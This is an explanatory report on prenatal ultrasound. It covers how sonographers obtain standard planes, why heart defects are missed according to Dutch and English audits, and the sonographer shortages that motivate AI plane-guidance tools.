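# AI Guidance for Inexperienced Sonographers in Prenatal Ultrasound

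## What a sonographer must do to obtain a standard plane

Prenatal ultrasound uses high-frequency sound to make pictures of a fetus. Health services use it to date a pregnancy, follow growth and look for structural defects. Most countries offer one routine scan for defects, the anomaly scan, near the middle of pregnancy. The guideline of the International Society of Ultrasound in Obstetrics and Gynecology (ISUOG, 2022) places it between about 18 and 24 weeks. England's guidance, *20-week screening scan* (updated May 2025), sets a window of 18 weeks to 20 weeks and 6 days and lists 11 conditions to screen for.

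A sonographer is anyone who performs prenatal ultrasound scans as part of their work, whether a radiographer, midwife, nurse or doctor. On each scan, the sonographer has to find a set of cross-sections of the fetus called standard planes, each defined by the structures that must appear in it. Beginners find this hard, and developers have built software that recognises the planes, grades them or suggests how to move the probe. Judging whether such software helps requires understanding what the sonographer is doing.

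### How the probe makes a slice

The sonographer holds the probe against the woman's abdomen. The probe sends short pulses of sound into the body and picks up the echoes that return from boundaries between tissues. Sound crosses soft tissue at about 1,540 metres a second, so an echo that arrives 130 millionths of a second after its pulse has come from a boundary 10 cm deep. The machine draws each echo as a dot at the right depth, brighter if the echo is stronger, so bone appears white and fluid black. Each pulse produces one line of dots, and the probe builds a picture by sending pulses along many neighbouring lines, spread out in a flat fan. Because the fan is only a few millimetres thick, the picture shows a single slice of the body and nothing in front of or behind it.

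The machine redraws the slice many times a second, so the picture changes as the sonographer moves the probe. The Fetal Medicine Foundation's *How to obtain cardiac views*, a course for people learning to scan the fetal heart, describes six probe movements, three within the plane of the slice and three out of it.

The in-plane moves are sliding the probe along the line of the fan, rocking it from side to side, and pressing. They leave the sonographer in the same slice but centre it, or show it from a better angle, clear of a shadow. Pressing can also push bowel out of the way or bring the fetus closer to the probe. Moving out of the plane produces a different slice. If the probe slides across the fan, the new slice is parallel to the old one, like the next slice of a loaf. Tilting swings the slice like a door with its hinge at the skin. Rotating the probe about its own axis turns a crosswise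 cut into a lengthwise one, and ISUOG's *Transducers, Image Production, Knobology and Scanning Planes*, a training lecture, recommends it for bringing the whole thigh bone into view. (The lecture's words for tilting are "angling" and "fanning", and for rocking, "dipping".)

Fetal movement makes this harder. The standard planes are defined by the fetus's anatomy, not the mother's, so when the fetus rolls over, a probe position that showed its heart may now show a shoulder. The sonographer must work out from a two-dimensional image how the fetus is lying, then choose how to move the probe. ISUOG's *The 6-Step Approach* calls obstetric scanning "inherently difficult", for reasons that include fetal movement, shadows over the target and the mother's build.

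Sonographers spend much of a scan searching for standard planes. For *SonoNet*, Baumgartner, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2016) collected 2,638 videos of entire examinations, which averaged more than 13 minutes and 20,000 frames. Very few of the frames showed a standard plane. Sonographers usually held the probe fairly still around a plane and moved it more while looking for one. In a smaller set of 17 scans, described in *Measuring proximity to standard planes during fetal brain ultrasound scanning* (Di Vece, Cirigliano and colleagues, 2024), three consultants moved the probe at about 13 mm a second and 14 less experienced doctors at about 25. An obstetrician nevertheless rated the two groups' head planes almost equally, at 4.67 and 4.61 out of 5. With only three consultants, this is weak evidence about whether moving the probe more slowly produces better planes.

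### One plane from start to finish

The plane used to measure head circumference is a good example. Head circumference is part of biometry, the measurement of the fetal head, abdomen and thigh bone to estimate age, growth or weight. It can date a pregnancy after 14 weeks if nobody has dated it earlier.

ISUOG's *Distinguishing Between Normal & Abnormal Appearances of the Skull & Brain* teaches a route to the plane. The sonographer starts with a lengthwise slice and finds the place where the neck meets the back of the skull. Turning the probe through 90 degrees makes the skull appear as an oval. Gentle tilting then moves the slice through the brain until the right structures come up together. For the measurement, ISUOG requires:

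- the thalami, a pair of rounded masses deep in the brain;
- a midline echo, from the membrane between the two halves of the brain, with a single break towards the front where a small fluid-filled space, the cavum septi pellucidi, interrupts it;
- two halves that look symmetrical;
- no cerebellum, the part of the brain low down at the back.

The beam should also meet the midline at about 90 degrees, though slight variations are acceptable. Each item on the list catches a particular wrong slice. If the cut is too high, the thalami are missing. If its back edge has dropped towards the neck, the cerebellum comes into view, and if it leans to one side the two halves no longer match. (English practice takes the measurement in a neighbouring plane, slightly higher, that shows the lateral ventricles, the fluid-filled chambers of the brain. Readings from either plane can go on the same growth charts.)

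The sonographer now freezes the picture, enlarges it and places calipers, the on-screen markers for measuring. Fitting an ellipse around the outside of the skull gives the circumference directly. The alternative is to measure the width of the head (the biparietal diameter, BPD) and its length (the occipitofrontal diameter, OFD) and calculate

HC = 1.62 × (BPD + OFD).

A rough model shows what a bad slice does to this number. Suppose the skull were a smooth egg 60 mm long, 47 mm wide and 47 mm high. The correct slice gives 1.62 × (47 + 60), or 173 mm. Now tip the slice so that its back edge drops by an angle θ. The width stays the same, but the length of the cut becomes

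60 ÷ √(cos²θ + (60/47)² sin²θ).

At 10 degrees the measured circumference is about 1 mm too short. At 20 degrees the length is 57.9 mm and the circumference is 170 mm, which is more than 3 mm too short. Head circumference grows by a little over a centimetre a week at this stage, so that shortfall means an error of about two days in the age of the fetus. A slice parallel to the correct one but 5 mm too high makes the circumference 4 mm too short, and one 10 mm too high makes it 16 mm too short, an error of about ten days. A sonographer should be able to detect the larger of these mistakes by checking the landmarks. The smaller ones are easier to miss, although Di Vece and colleagues note that a parallel shift of 5 mm may already lose key structures.

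A sideways tilt doesn't change the measurements of this egg, because the egg is round in that direction, but it would put the two halves of the brain at different levels and make them hard to compare. Real skulls are less regular, and whether a tilt makes a measurement too large or too small depends on the shape of the body part. The abdomen is closer to a tube, so a slanted cut through it is too long. A tilt of 20 degrees adds about 6% to one diameter and 3% to the circumference, which is one reason to want an abdominal slice as circular as possible. Rotating the image within its own plane doesn't affect any measurement.

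The ISUOG (2019) biometry guideline reproduces a six-point score that supervisors can use to grade head images. Four points are for the slice itself, one each for symmetry, visible thalami, a visible cavum and no visible cerebellum. The other two are for a head that fills more than half the picture and for correctly placed calipers. Small faults matter more when the sonographer combines measurements to estimate fetal weight, because the errors multiply. The guideline describes errors of 10 to 15% in estimated weight as common.

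### The planes of the anomaly scan

The head plane is one of many standard planes. *Artificial Intelligence to Assist in the Screening Fetal Anomaly Ultrasound Scan (PROMETHEUS)*, a British trial by Day, Matthew and colleagues (2025), used 13 planes from the UK screening programme. Baumgartner's group had earlier used a nearly identical set, with slightly different views of the heart.

| Region | Plane | Measurement | What the sonographer checks |
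|---|---|---|---|
| Head | Transventricular | Head circumference, biparietal diameter | Skull intact; ventricles not enlarged |
| Head | Cerebellar | None in this set | Shape of the cerebellum; fluid space behind it |
| Face | Profile | None | Jaw, forehead, nasal bone |
| Face | Coronal view of the lips | None | Cleft lip |
| Chest | Four-chamber view | None | Heart's chambers, size and position |
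| Chest | Left ventricular outflow tract | None | Aorta leaving the left side of the heart |
| Chest | Right ventricular outflow tract, or three-vessel view | None | Pulmonary artery leaving the right side |
| Chest | Three-vessel and trachea view | None | Great vessels beside the windpipe |
| Abdomen | Abdomen | Abdominal circumference | Stomach present and on the left |
| Abdomen | Transverse view of the kidneys | None | Both kidneys present; no swelling |
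| Spine | Coronal | None | Vertebrae |
| Spine | Sagittal | None | Vertebrae; unbroken skin over them |
| Limbs | Femur | Femur length | Abnormally short bone |

Sonographers take all four measurements on three planes, which they also use for checking. They use the other ten only for checking, except that English sonographers also measure the width of the cerebellum. Four of the ten show the heart because a defect can lie outside the four-chamber view. In transposition of the great arteries, for example, the two main vessels leave the wrong sides of the heart. ISUOG recommends the outflow views to catch such defects.

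The English programme requires sonographers to store images of six sections, none of them of the heart. They must assess the heart views but need not save them, so a later auditor may have no heart images to check. A sonographer may also have to learn more than thirteen planes. ISUOG's *The 20 + 2 Planes Approach to the Routine Mid Trimester Scan* adds, among others, the eyes, bladder, hands, feet and the place where the cord enters the abdomen, along with two sweeps over the whole body.

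### Three tasks and the ways they fail

During a scan, the sonographer obtains images, takes any required measurements, and checks for abnormalities. Someone skilled at one of these tasks may not be skilled at the next. *How to apply the 20 + 2-planes method* (Chudleigh and Cohen‑Overbeek, 2025) describes one difficulty newcomers have with the third task, which is knowing which criteria to use when deciding whether a structure is normal for the age of the fetus. In a routine scan, the sonographer tries to confirm that each structure is normal and refers the woman to a more experienced colleague if this isn't possible. The sonographer does not need to make a diagnosis.

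An acquisition error is a failure to obtain an adequate image of a structure, and a recognition error is a failure to notice an abnormality that an adequate image shows. For example, a sonographer may miss transposition of the great arteries because they never get a clear view of the vessels leaving the heart. This is an acquisition error, and the sonographer needs help with the probe. Another sonographer may get a clear view but pass it as normal, even though the vessels run side by side instead of crossing. This is a recognition error, and the sonographer needs help interpreting the image.

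A fetal defect can be the reason a sonographer cannot obtain a standard plane. In one severe brain malformation, the midline echo is missing, so tilting the probe cannot produce it. ISUOG treats persistent failure to see the stomach or bladder as grounds for referral. A beginner may attribute such a failure to their own lack of skill, or settle for a nearby plane that looks more like the textbook image.

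Ordinary acquisition errors tend to leave a scan visibly incomplete. If the position of the fetus or the mother's build spoils the images, the English rules require that the woman be offered one repeat scan, to be completed by 23 weeks. If that also fails, the sonographer tells her that screening is incomplete and records it. ISUOG likewise advises a repeat scan or another examiner, and reports that abnormalities are eventually found after 0.5 to 5% of incomplete scans. These steps all depend on someone recognising that the scan is incomplete.

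A masked error is a mistake that goes unnoticed because a tool's output makes the scan look complete or normal. It can hide a failure of either kind. The software in the trial by Day and colleagues saved images automatically and showed a progress bar for each plane, but did not diagnose anything. A full bar meant that the software had saved pictures it classed as, for example, the four-chamber view. A sonographer who took the full bar to mean that the heart was normal would make a masked error if the pictures were poor, or if they were good pictures of an abnormal heart.

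### Measuring whether a scan finds disease

Sensitivity is the share of affected fetuses that a scan flags, and specificity is the share of unaffected fetuses that it clears. The same trial studied congenital heart disease (CHD), meaning structural heart defects present before birth. In unassisted scans, sonographers flagged 20 of 26 fetuses with CHD, a sensitivity of 77%, and cleared 48 of 52 without it, a specificity of 92%. A scan counted as positive if the sonographer reported a heart view as abnormal or not seen and also referred the woman to specialists, so a missing view that led to a referral could count as a detection.

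When defects are rare, screening with a specificity of 92% flags many more healthy fetuses than affected ones. Among 1,000 fetuses of whom 10 have a heart defect, screening at the same rates would find about 8 of the 10 and send about 76 healthy ones to a specialist.

Trials of new tools often test for non-inferiority, which means that the new method is not worse than the old one by more than a margin the researchers set beforehand. Suppose the margin is 10 percentage points, and the old method finds 80 of 100 affected fetuses while the new one finds 78 of another 100. The observed gap is only 2 points, but the 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true differences that fits the data, runs from 13 points worse to 9 points better. Because that interval includes differences of more than 10 points worse, the trial has not shown non-inferiority. With 1,000 affected fetuses in each group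 and the same percentages, the interval runs from about 6 points worse to 2 points better, and the new method passes. A wider margin is easier to meet. Day and colleagues set theirs at 25 points, which even the smaller trial in this example would meet.

Suppose a defect is visible in only one plane, and nobody refers a woman merely because that plane is missing. The scan's sensitivity for the defect is then the chance of obtaining the plane multiplied by the chance of noticing the defect in it. A beginner who obtains the plane in 70% of scans and notices the defect in 60% of those finds 42% of cases. If software helps the beginner obtain the plane in 95% of scans and the beginner still notices the defect in 60% of those, detection rises to 57%. But if the beginner also comes to trust the software's confirmation of the plane and looks less carefully, noticing the defect in only 44%, detection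 falls back to 42%, even though more scans include the plane.

Evaluations of these tools should test whether inexperienced people obtain more and better planes with them, and whether they find more of the defects present without referring many more healthy pregnancies. A study that counts good planes or minutes saved tests only the first.

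## What hospital records show about operator skill and missed defects

Software that helps people obtain standard planes can prevent only acquisition errors. Researchers have tried to count these errors by reviewing the records of babies born with congenital heart disease (CHD). CHD suits this kind of study because it is common, affecting about 5 to 8 in every thousand live births, and because a severe defect missed during pregnancy usually makes the baby ill within months.

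### How often sonographers find heart defects

The National Institute for Cardiovascular Outcomes Research (NICOR) runs the UK's audit of children's heart procedures. In 2018/19, 50% of infants who needed a procedure in their first year had been diagnosed before birth, according to NICOR's *National Congenital Heart Disease Audit (NCHDA) 2020 Summary Report (2018/19 data)* (2020). In 2020/21, the rate was 52% (NICOR, 2022). The audit's report for 2023/24 again gives 52% and describes a plateau, as quoted by the campaign group Molly's Missing Views in *Update 52; NICOR Annual CHD Report 2025* (2025).

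Huang, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Congenital heart disease in England*, linked national registers and found that 7,173 of 11,265 cases due between 2018 and 2020, or 63.7%, were detected before birth. Much of the gap between this rate and the UK audit's lower one arises because the audit leaves out pregnancies that parents ended after a diagnosis. Huang and colleagues included 1,766 terminations and counted all of them as detected. Without them, the rate falls to 5,407 out of 9,499, or 57%. *Critical congenital heart disease*, an Irish study, also makes the point that figures omitting terminations and early deaths understate how well screening performs.

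Detection rates also depend heavily on the defect. The table compares some of Huang and colleagues' figures with those from *Detection rates of a national fetal anomaly screening programme* (2022), which audited only the English anomaly scan.

| Defect | What is wrong | Found at any time before birth | Found at the anomaly scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypoplastic left heart syndrome | Left side of the heart is too small to work | 94% | 93% |
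| Transposition of the great arteries | The two main vessels leave the wrong sides | 86% | 85% |
| Atrioventricular septal defect | Hole in the centre of the heart | 81% | 69% |
| Tetralogy of Fallot | Hole between the lower chambers, with a narrowed path to the lungs | 78% | 75% |
| Isolated ventricular septal defect | Hole between the lower chambers only | 45% | Not in the audit |
| Totally anomalous pulmonary venous connection | Veins from the lungs join the wrong part of the circulation | 19% | Not in the audit |

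Defects that distort the four-chamber view are generally easier to find than those that appear only in views of the outflow vessels. In Alberta, doctors diagnosed 82% of the four-chamber defects and 66% of the outflow defects before birth, according to *Prenatal Diagnosis Rate of Critical Congenital Heart Disease Remains Inadequate*. The same paper reports that 34% of American infants who needed heart surgery by six months of age between 2006 and 2012 were diagnosed before birth. American rates have risen since then, according to HealthDay's *Prenatal Detection Rates of Congenital Heart Disease Increasing Over Time* (2025), which describes a continuous increase among 108,512 infants treated up to 2023.

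Detection varies within England too. Huang and colleagues found rates of 69% in the south-east and 54% in the Northern region. The UK audit reported a wider spread between smaller areas. Over the three years to 2023, the rate was 24% in Cornwall and the Isles of Scilly and 65% in South West London, as quoted by Molly's Missing Views in *Update 4; 2024 National Congenital Heart Disease Audit is published* (2024).

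Some of that spread is due to chance. Huang and colleagues' national totals imply that an area with 5,000 births a year would have about 38 infants needing a procedure over three years. If the true detection rate were 52% everywhere, the observed rates in areas of that size would still usually range from 36% to 68%. A rate of 24% is well below that range.

Missed appointments don't explain the regional differences either. In every English region, between 98.3% and 99.2% of eligible women had the anomaly scan in the last quarter of 2024, according to *Antenatal and newborn screening KPI data*. Uneven skill is a plausible explanation, but so are differences in equipment, staffing and the number of parents who end a pregnancy after a diagnosis. Telling these explanations apart requires reviewing the scans themselves.

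### An audit of the stored pictures

van Nisselrooij, Teunissen and colleagues (2020), in *Why are congenital heart defects being missed?*, did this in the north-west of the Netherlands. They used a regional registry of severe CHD, meaning a defect that needs surgery or a catheter procedure in the first year of life. Dutch sonographers must pass a national examination before they do anomaly scans, and every two years assessors grade three of each sonographer's scans, chosen at random. The study is therefore about qualified sonographers, not beginners.

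The registry listed 198 children born in 2015 and 2016 with severe CHD and no other anomaly. The researchers excluded 12 who had died and 11 whose mothers had gone to a specialist for the scan instead. Another 61 mothers declined or didn't reply. In the remaining 114 cases, sonographers had detected 56 of the defects at the anomaly scan and missed 58. Screening centres could still supply pictures for 92 of the scans, including 47 of the detected defects and 45 of the missed ones.

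Two experts graded four views of the heart in each scan: the four-chamber view, the three-vessel view and the two outflow views. Each view earned up to five points, one for each feature it should show. The features of the four-chamber view included both upper chambers, both lower chambers and the wall between the lower ones. The experts considered a total of 12 out of 20 points adequate.

Scans in which defects were missed averaged 9.4 points, compared with 14.2 for those in which defects were detected. In the missed group, 29 of 45 scans scored below 12 points, compared with 14 of 44 in the detected group. At least one view was absent from 47% of scans in the missed group and 22% in the detected group. The outflow views were especially poor in the missed group, averaging 1.9 out of 5 points per view, compared with 3.3 in the detected group.

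The researchers then sorted the 45 misses by cause:

- In 22 (49%), the planes were poor and the experts could not clearly see the defect.
- In 14 (31%), the experts could see the defect but the sonographer had not recognised it.
- In 9 (20%), the planes were adequate and the experts could not see a defect either. The researchers called these misses inevitable.

Only 7 of the 14 unrecognised defects were in scans with adequate quality scores, although the paper's abstract describes all 14 as missed "despite adequate quality of the images". The researchers put scans in this group regardless of score. Of the 45 missed scans, 16 reached the 12 points needed for adequate quality, and 9 of those were the inevitable misses, which leaves 7 unrecognised defects. The other 7 were in scans that scored badly overall but still contained a picture of the defect. In one case of tetralogy of Fallot, the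 scan scored just 6 points, but the miss was still a recognition error because the experts could see the hole between the lower chambers and a pulmonary artery that was too small.

The kind of error depended on the defect. Ten of the 22 defects missed because of poor imaging planes were holes between the heart's lower chambers. Seven of the 14 unrecognised defects were coarctations, which are narrowings of the aorta. The signs of coarctation on a mid-pregnancy scan can be as slight as one side of the heart looking a little smaller than the other.

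### How much perfect planes could recover

The Dutch proportions give a rough ceiling on what help with acquisition can achieve. Out of 100 missed defects:

| What the stored pictures showed | Scans in the study | Out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Poor planes, defect not clearly visible | 22 | 49 |
| Low score, but defect visible | 7 | 16 |
| Adequate score and defect visible | 7 | 16 |
| Adequate score, defect not visible | 9 | 20 |

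(The last column adds up to 101 because of rounding.)

A tool that gave every sonographer perfect planes but no help in interpreting them could recover the 49 defects in the first row, provided that all of them appeared in the new planes and the sonographer noticed them. The 31 defects that were already visible would remain as recognition errors, and 20 would still not be visible. Better planes might also make some of the defects in the second row more obvious. If they did so in every case, the tool would recover 64 out of 100, but nothing in the study suggests that it would.

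Perfect planes would probably add fewer than 49 detections. In the study, sonographers detected the defect in 30 (65%) of the 46 scans that already had adequate scores. At that rate, they would detect 32 of the 49 with perfect planes and miss the other 17 for the same reasons they miss defects in good planes now. Detection among all affected fetuses would rise from 49% to about 65%, compared with a maximum of 74% if sonographers detected all 49.

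Even the lower estimate may be too high. A sonographer who suspects a defect may spend longer on the heart and save better pictures, so some of the good scans in the detected group may be a result of detection rather than its cause. Beginners probably obtain more bad planes than these sonographers did, which leaves more for a tool to recover, but they may also recognise fewer of the defects that the new planes reveal.

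The experts' 31% is also uncertain. The experts didn't know which defects the sonographers had detected, but they knew that every heart they looked at was abnormal, because the researchers couldn't obtain scans of healthy fetuses to mix in. Knowing that a defect is present makes subtle signs easier to see.

Two of the same researchers avoided this problem in a later study of the Dutch first-trimester scan. *Undetected cases after implementation of first-trimester anomaly scan in low-risk population* (Bronsgeest, Lust and colleagues, 2026) found 23 fetuses with major anomalies among 127,979 whose scans sonographers had passed as normal. All 23 had defects of a kind the researchers expected to be detectable at that stage, such as a missing part of a limb. This time the experts graded pictures of these fetuses mixed with pictures of 19 healthy ones, without knowing which were which.

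Experts reviewing the stored images suspected an anomaly in only 6 of the 23 affected fetuses, and in 2 of the 19 healthy ones. At least one compulsory plane was missing from 12 of the 23 affected scans, compared with 4 of the 19 healthy ones. These results support the view that acquisition is a large part of the problem, and show that experts can sometimes recover little from stored images. All five fetuses with hydrops, a build-up of fluid in the body, had the required planes, which looked normal. The researchers think most of these cases developed after the scan. The scans were done earlier in pregnancy than those in the heart study and the defects were different, so 6 out of 23 can't replace that study's 31%, but it is a reason to treat 31% as a high estimate.

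### Skill or circumstance

Van Nisselrooij and colleagues concluded that a sonographer's skill matters more in missed defects than circumstances such as the mother being overweight or the fetus lying awkwardly. If those circumstances were the main cause, better technique would help less. The evidence on fetal position is fairly convincing. The fetus lay with its spine towards the probe, which hides the heart, in 4 of the missed cases and 3 of the detected ones. Most sonographers had apparently waited for the fetus to turn.

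The evidence on weight is weaker than the conclusion suggests. Among mothers with a recorded weight, 22 of 41 (54%) in the missed group had a body mass index above 25, against 17 of 50 (34%) in the detected group. The difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.06), but the 95% confidence interval runs from no difference to about 40 percentage points, so the study is too small to rule out a substantial effect. Previous abdominal surgery was also more common in the missed group (33% against 10%), though the researchers lacked this information for 39% of cases.

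The sonographers' other work provides a better argument that skill matters. The researchers looked up routine quality checks on 14 of those who had missed a defect. Of 42 scans of normal pregnancies, 14% had inadequate heart views, which was no worse than the 21% among 40 sonographers picked at random. Yet 64% of the scans with missed defects were inadequate. The two sets of scans were graded differently, so the size of the gap is unreliable, but sonographers who could obtain the standard planes in a normal heart seem to have often failed to do so in an abnormal one. The researchers call this a lack of "adaptational skills". Testing plane-finding software only on healthy fetuses would not show whether it helps with abnormal hearts.

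Sonographers who did more anomaly scans a year scored slightly higher for heart views, with 0.6 more points out of 20 for each additional 100 scans (confidence interval 0 to 1.2). The missed and detected groups were 4.8 points apart, so on this estimate it would take about 800 more scans a year to close the gap. Sonographers in the missed group averaged 343 scans a year and those in the detected group averaged 410, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Years of experience made no detectable difference, with an average of 5.6 in both groups. The researchers recommend large screening centres where each sonographer does many scans. Their data are compatible with that advice but don't show that following it would raise detection.

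### Disagreement over measurements

Operators also differ in biometry, where there is usually no abnormality to recognise. Sarris, Ioannou and colleagues (2012), in *Intra- and interobserver variability in fetal ultrasound measurements*, had experienced sonographers measure the same fetuses independently. The sample comprised 175 scans of 140 fetuses between 14 and 41 weeks. The researchers calculated 95% limits of agreement, the range that contains 95% of the differences between two readings:

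| Measurement | Same sonographer, repeated | Two different sonographers |
|---|---|---|
| Head circumference | ±3.0% | ±4.9% |
| Abdominal circumference | ±5.3% | ±8.8% |
| Femur length | ±6.6% | ±11.1% |

For a head circumference of 173 mm, a difference of 4.9% is about 8.5 mm, or nearly six days' growth. That is more than the error from tilting the slice by 20 degrees in the egg-shaped model of the skull. The problem is greater when sonographers follow growth over several visits. At about 32 weeks the abdominal circumference is roughly 280 mm and grows about 10 mm a week, but two experienced sonographers could differ by 25 mm on the same day. If one measures the fetus at the first visit and the other at the next, a healthy fetus may appear to have stopped growing.

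Much of this scatter would remain if the same person did every scan. In *Reduced growth velocity across the third trimester is associated with placental insufficiency*, two operators scanned 24 women at 28 weeks and 29 women at 36 weeks without seeing each other's results. The coefficient of variation (the scatter of readings as a percentage of their average) ranged from 3.4% to 6.3% between the two operators, depending on the measurement, and from 3.9% to 5.5% when one operator repeated the measurements.

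Training can make sonographers' measurements agree more closely without improving the image planes they capture. In *Standardization of fetal ultrasound biometry measurements* (Sarris, Ioannou and colleagues, 2011), nine experienced sonographers from eight countries practised together before a study of fetal growth. Their measurements agreed more closely with each successive session, but their image scores did not improve. The closer agreement may have come from learning to place the calipers in the same way.

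None of these studies shows how many scans a trainee needs to become competent. The nine sonographers were already experts, and the Dutch registry study compared people who had all passed an examination. Measuring a learning curve would require following beginners from their first scans and grading their planes, measurements and ability to recognise defects separately, since the three may improve at different rates. Many trainees have no organised course. *Evaluation of a novel fetal echocardiography training programme*, an Irish study, cites a 2017 survey of obstetric and gynaecological trainees in 26 European countries, 16 of which offered no theoretical or structured practical training in ultrasound.

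### Views that nobody saved

Stored pictures don't show whether a sonographer never obtained a missing view or obtained it but didn't save it. Van Nisselrooij and colleagues had to count both as missing, although Dutch rules require sonographers to save the heart views. A still picture also leaves out most of what the sonographer saw on the moving screen. If a sonographer saw an abnormal heart clearly, failed to recognise the defect and then froze a blurred frame, the miss would be counted under poor planes. Such errors would make the 49% for poor planes too high and the 31% for unrecognised defects too low.

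An audit like the Dutch one would often be impossible in England, where hospitals don't have to keep heart views. Molly's Missing Views sent freedom-of-information requests to NHS trusts, the bodies that run English hospitals, and published its counts in *Update 40; Who is doing what exactly* (2024). Of 118 trusts, 48 kept no heart views, 55 kept only still images and 11 kept stills and video clips. Practice can differ even within a trust, as Royal Devon's *Fetal cardiac views* (2024) shows. Its eastern service doesn't routinely keep heart views after a normal scan, while its northern service stores stills of five views. In a survey of 158 sonographers that Rhodes presented, some respondents blamed limited storage space and archiving systems that block video clips.

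The campaigners wanted to check whether trusts that keep no pictures also find fewer defects, but NHS England refused to release detection rates for individual trusts. The Information Commissioner upheld the refusal in 2025, according to the group's *Update 60; ICO decision notice* (2025).

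## What workforce surveys show about the shortage of sonographers

Van Nisselrooij and colleagues recommended large screening centres where each sonographer does many scans. But many hospitals can't fill their existing sonographer posts, and this shortage is one of the main arguments for using AI in prenatal ultrasound.

### The British census

The Society of Radiographers is a professional body and trade union whose members include sonographers. Between December 2024 and January 2025, it surveyed managers of ultrasound services across the UK. The Society's *Sonography vacancy rates have increased dramatically, SoR ultrasound census reveals* (2026) reports an overall vacancy rate of 24.2%, with 25.3% in the NHS and 11.6% in the independent sector. Managers expected 7.6% of sonographers to retire within a year, up from 4.6% in 2019.

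The vacancy rate is the percentage of budgeted posts that are unfilled, with part-time posts counted as fractions. The Society and College of Radiographers' *Ultrasound Workforce UK Census 2019* (2019) reports rates of 11.7% in 2009, 10.9% in 2011, 18.1% in 2014 and 12.6% in 2019. The rate has almost doubled since 2019, but it is only about 6 percentage points higher than in 2014.

Vacancy rates vary widely by region. Storey's report for the radio station LBC, *Pregnant women and cancer patients put at risk due to sonographer shortages*, gives 38.2% for the South East, 34.6% for London, 30% for the North West and 11% for the North East and Yorkshire. Huang and colleagues found higher detection rates for heart defects in the South East than in the Northern region, although the South East now has a far higher vacancy rate. The two sets of figures are about five years apart and use different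 regional boundaries, but they don't support the idea that vacancies explain why some regions miss more defects.

The 153 responses analysed in the 2025 census came from managers who chose to reply, and those struggling to recruit may have been more likely to do so. Only 70 providers responded to the 2019 census, so some of the increase may reflect a different set of hospitals. A shift between the NHS and the independent sector is unlikely to explain the increase, because the 2025 rates imply that about 92% of posts were in the NHS, and NHS bodies made up 93% of respondents in 2019. The regional figures are less reliable. The 2019 report warned that its regional figures might not be representative, and the 2025 sample averages only about 15 responses for each English region or other UK country.

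In 2019, 48% of respondents regularly used agency sonographers and 75% had staff working extra hours, so a vacancy rate of 24% doesn't mean that hospitals do 24% fewer scans. The figures also cover every kind of ultrasound, not just pregnancy scans. The Society lobbies for better careers and statutory regulation for sonographers, and a high vacancy rate helps its case. That doesn't make the figure wrong, but an independent count would be more persuasive.

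### How shortages reach pregnant women

Despite the shortages, nearly all eligible women in England still have the anomaly scan. In the Society of Radiographers' *SoR president Katie Thompson appears in national media over sonographer shortage* (2026), Thompson, who is also a practising sonographer, says hospitals try to do routine screening scans on time. This leaves less room for growth scans later in pregnancy, some of which are needed within 24 or 36 hours. She says hospitals sometimes bring in sonographers from other areas to keep antenatal clinics running, but "at the expense of those other services".

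Chudleigh's *Finding a Realistic Balance* presents preliminary data from five British maternity units with 24,825 deliveries in 2024. Scans after 23 weeks made up 61% of the total, excluding early pregnancy clinics. Women had an average of 3.59 scans after 23 weeks, compared with 1.14 between 18 and 23 weeks.

Chudleigh also calculated what a department with 5,000 pregnancies a year, nine full-time sonographers and seven machines could manage. Routine screening and an early pregnancy clinic take 6,156 hours a year. That leaves 8,829 hours of sonographers' time and 6,969 hours of machine time. Three more half-hour scans for every woman would take 7,500 hours, so the department would have enough sonographers' time but not enough machine time.

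The result depends on how sonographers spend the week. The calculation allows for holidays and one day of training. If sonographers also spend a fifth of their time on meetings, breaks and professional development, which is close to Chudleigh's estimate, they have only about 5,800 hours left and staff time becomes the limit. With 11 sonographers, the average in the five units, the number of machines is the limit again. Such a hospital would gain little from extra operators unless it also bought machines.

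The Society of Radiographers' *SoR ultrasound manifesto calls for halt to recruitment freezes* (2026) reports that demand for sonographers' work is growing by an estimated 5.9% a year. At that rate, demand would double in about 12 years.

### Other rich countries

The American Society of Radiologic Technologists (ASRT, 2025) found a vacancy rate of 12.4% for sonography in the United States, down from 16.7% in 2023. Only 475 of the 18,419 managers it emailed (2.6%) completed the survey. The reported margin of error of 4.4 percentage points accounts for random sampling error, but not for any differences between the managers who replied and those who didn't.

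In Australia, 96% of major employers reported a shortage of sonographers in a 2024 survey, according to the Australasian Sonographers Association's *The Australian Sonography Workforce* (2025). They estimated the undersupply at 20 to 30% and had particular trouble finding obstetric and cardiac sonographers. Yet the number of accredited sonographers grew by 59% over the past decade, faster than the 43% growth in scans funded by Medicare, the public insurance scheme. Part-time work may partly explain the discrepancy, since 54% of sonographers now work part-time, up from 35% in 2010.

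The Australasian Sonographers Association's *Aotearoa New Zealand Sonography Workforce* (2026) reports that New Zealand's government estimated in 2024 that the country needed 70 more full-time sonographers, or 11.5% of the total. The government's estimate a year earlier was more than 120. New Zealand has 15 sonographers per 100,000 people and Australia has about 31, but both report shortages. A shortage here means too few staff for the scans that a country's doctors order and someone pays for, so the percentages are hard to compare between countries.

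Cost can be a barrier to prenatal ultrasound as well as staffing, even in rich countries. Some New Zealand women pay more than $150 per scan, and the sonographers' union APEX argues that the charge deters them, according to Scoop's *Sonographers Union Calls For Health New Zealand To Provide Consistent Pre-Natal Ultrasound*.

### One scan before 24 weeks

The World Health Organization (WHO) has recommended since 2016 that every pregnant woman have one ultrasound scan before 24 weeks, and it kept the recommendation after reviewing the evidence again (WHO, 2022). The scan should show where the pregnancy is, whether the heart is beating, how many fetuses there are, and their size and age. Staff with the skills may also check the head, heart, spine and other parts. The basic scan therefore requires much less than an anomaly scan.

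In trials conducted mostly in rich countries, routine second-trimester scans reduced unnoticed multiple pregnancies by about 94% and roughly halved the number of labours induced because a pregnancy seemed overdue. But the scans made little or no difference to deaths around the time of birth (risk ratio 0.90, confidence interval 0.71 to 1.14).

WHO tracks progress by the share of pregnant women who have a scan before 24 weeks (Noguchi, Bucagu and Tunçalp, 2023, *Strengthening antenatal care services for all*). Published studies often record only whether a woman had any scan. *Investigating the use of ultrasonography for the antenatal diagnosis*, a review of 21 studies in 12 countries, found rates from 6.8% in Tanzania to 98.8% in China, with a median of 50.0% in Africa and 90.7% in Asia. Some of these studies covered only babies in hospital with birth defects, whose mothers may not be typical.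 A later review of African studies, *Knowledge and utilization of obstetric ultrasound and associated factors*, put the share at 63.3% (confidence interval 52% to 75%). The share scanned before 24 weeks is probably lower.

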